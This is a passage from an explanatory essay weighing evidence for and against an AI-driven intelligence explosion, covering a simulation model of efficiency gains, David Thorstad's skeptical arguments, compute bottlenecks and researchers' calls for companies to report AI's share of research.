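| Return from efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

When he drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, a software-driven explosion followed in 49 percent of the draws. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of them. An explosion never happened in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85 percent of the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

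The 49 percent is not really a forecast, because Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments and assumes that capability and efficiency will keep responding to technology in the same way for as long as progress continues. Researchers can still use the model to decide what to measure next. It also suggests that, on current trends, companies are more likely to be held back by being unable to run enough copies of a capable system than by the usual worry, that AI will remain unable to do some essential part of research.

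Better measurements might still not settle the matter. Ord points out that a period of accelerating progress does not prove that the acceleration will continue, or rule out an earlier limit. A loop can be above the threshold for a while and then fall below it, or the reverse. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also notes that existing tests do not show how much an improvement in AI research ability speeds up later research.

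### The case for and against a runaway

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the prediction of runaway progress is extraordinary and needs strong evidence, which its supporters have not provided. He doubts the prediction because ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, and physical resources are limited. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in what computers can do, for example in chess.

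Walsh's point about logarithmic scales counts against Thorstad's argument about linear gains. Chess ratings are on such a scale, as Ord explains, so each equal rise in rating multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor. Thorstad's argument about ideas is better supported, but it doesn't settle whether progress would run away, because that depends on *r*, and the available estimates fall on both sides of 1.

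His point about bottlenecks has held up best. Forethought accepts that limited computing power and long training runs will slow progress, and disagrees with him mainly about whether researchers can find ways around them. It lists plausible workarounds, but their plausibility isn't evidence that any of them will be good enough. Whitfill and Wu's evidence is consistent with either view.

Chan and colleagues include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They conclude that there is a coherent route to a software-driven explosion, and agree with Cunningham and colleagues that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold. Several work for companies trying to automate AI research, which gives them knowledge that outsiders lack and a stake in how people see the technology.

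They may also be defending a weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean only that AI compresses years of progress into months or less. Someone could agree with Thorstad that a singularity is unlikely and still expect several years of extremely rapid change.

Thorstad asks whether people have good reason to believe the hypothesis, while Chan and colleagues ask whether governments should prepare in case it is true. A risk can be worth preparing for even if it probably won't happen. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI performs and how they divide spending among people, experiments and AI labor. Economists need these figures to estimate the strength of the loop.

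Even a real acceleration might be narrow. AI may get much better at work that a computer can check quickly, such as making code faster or proving theorems, without improving as much elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. The loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research, so it could speed up while general capability lagged behind. But an AI researcher might also discover a better way to learn, which could help with everything.

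Revenue could keep progress accelerating even if software improvements alone could not. More capable AI brings in more money, which pays for chips and data, which make AI more capable. This loop is slower than one driven by software alone, and shortages of electricity or capital, or public opposition, can limit it. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

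Change could be very fast without a runaway. Ord considers what would happen if AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up never grew. Each year would then bring as much progress as human researchers make in a decade, and people would have a tenth of the time to deal with each new system.
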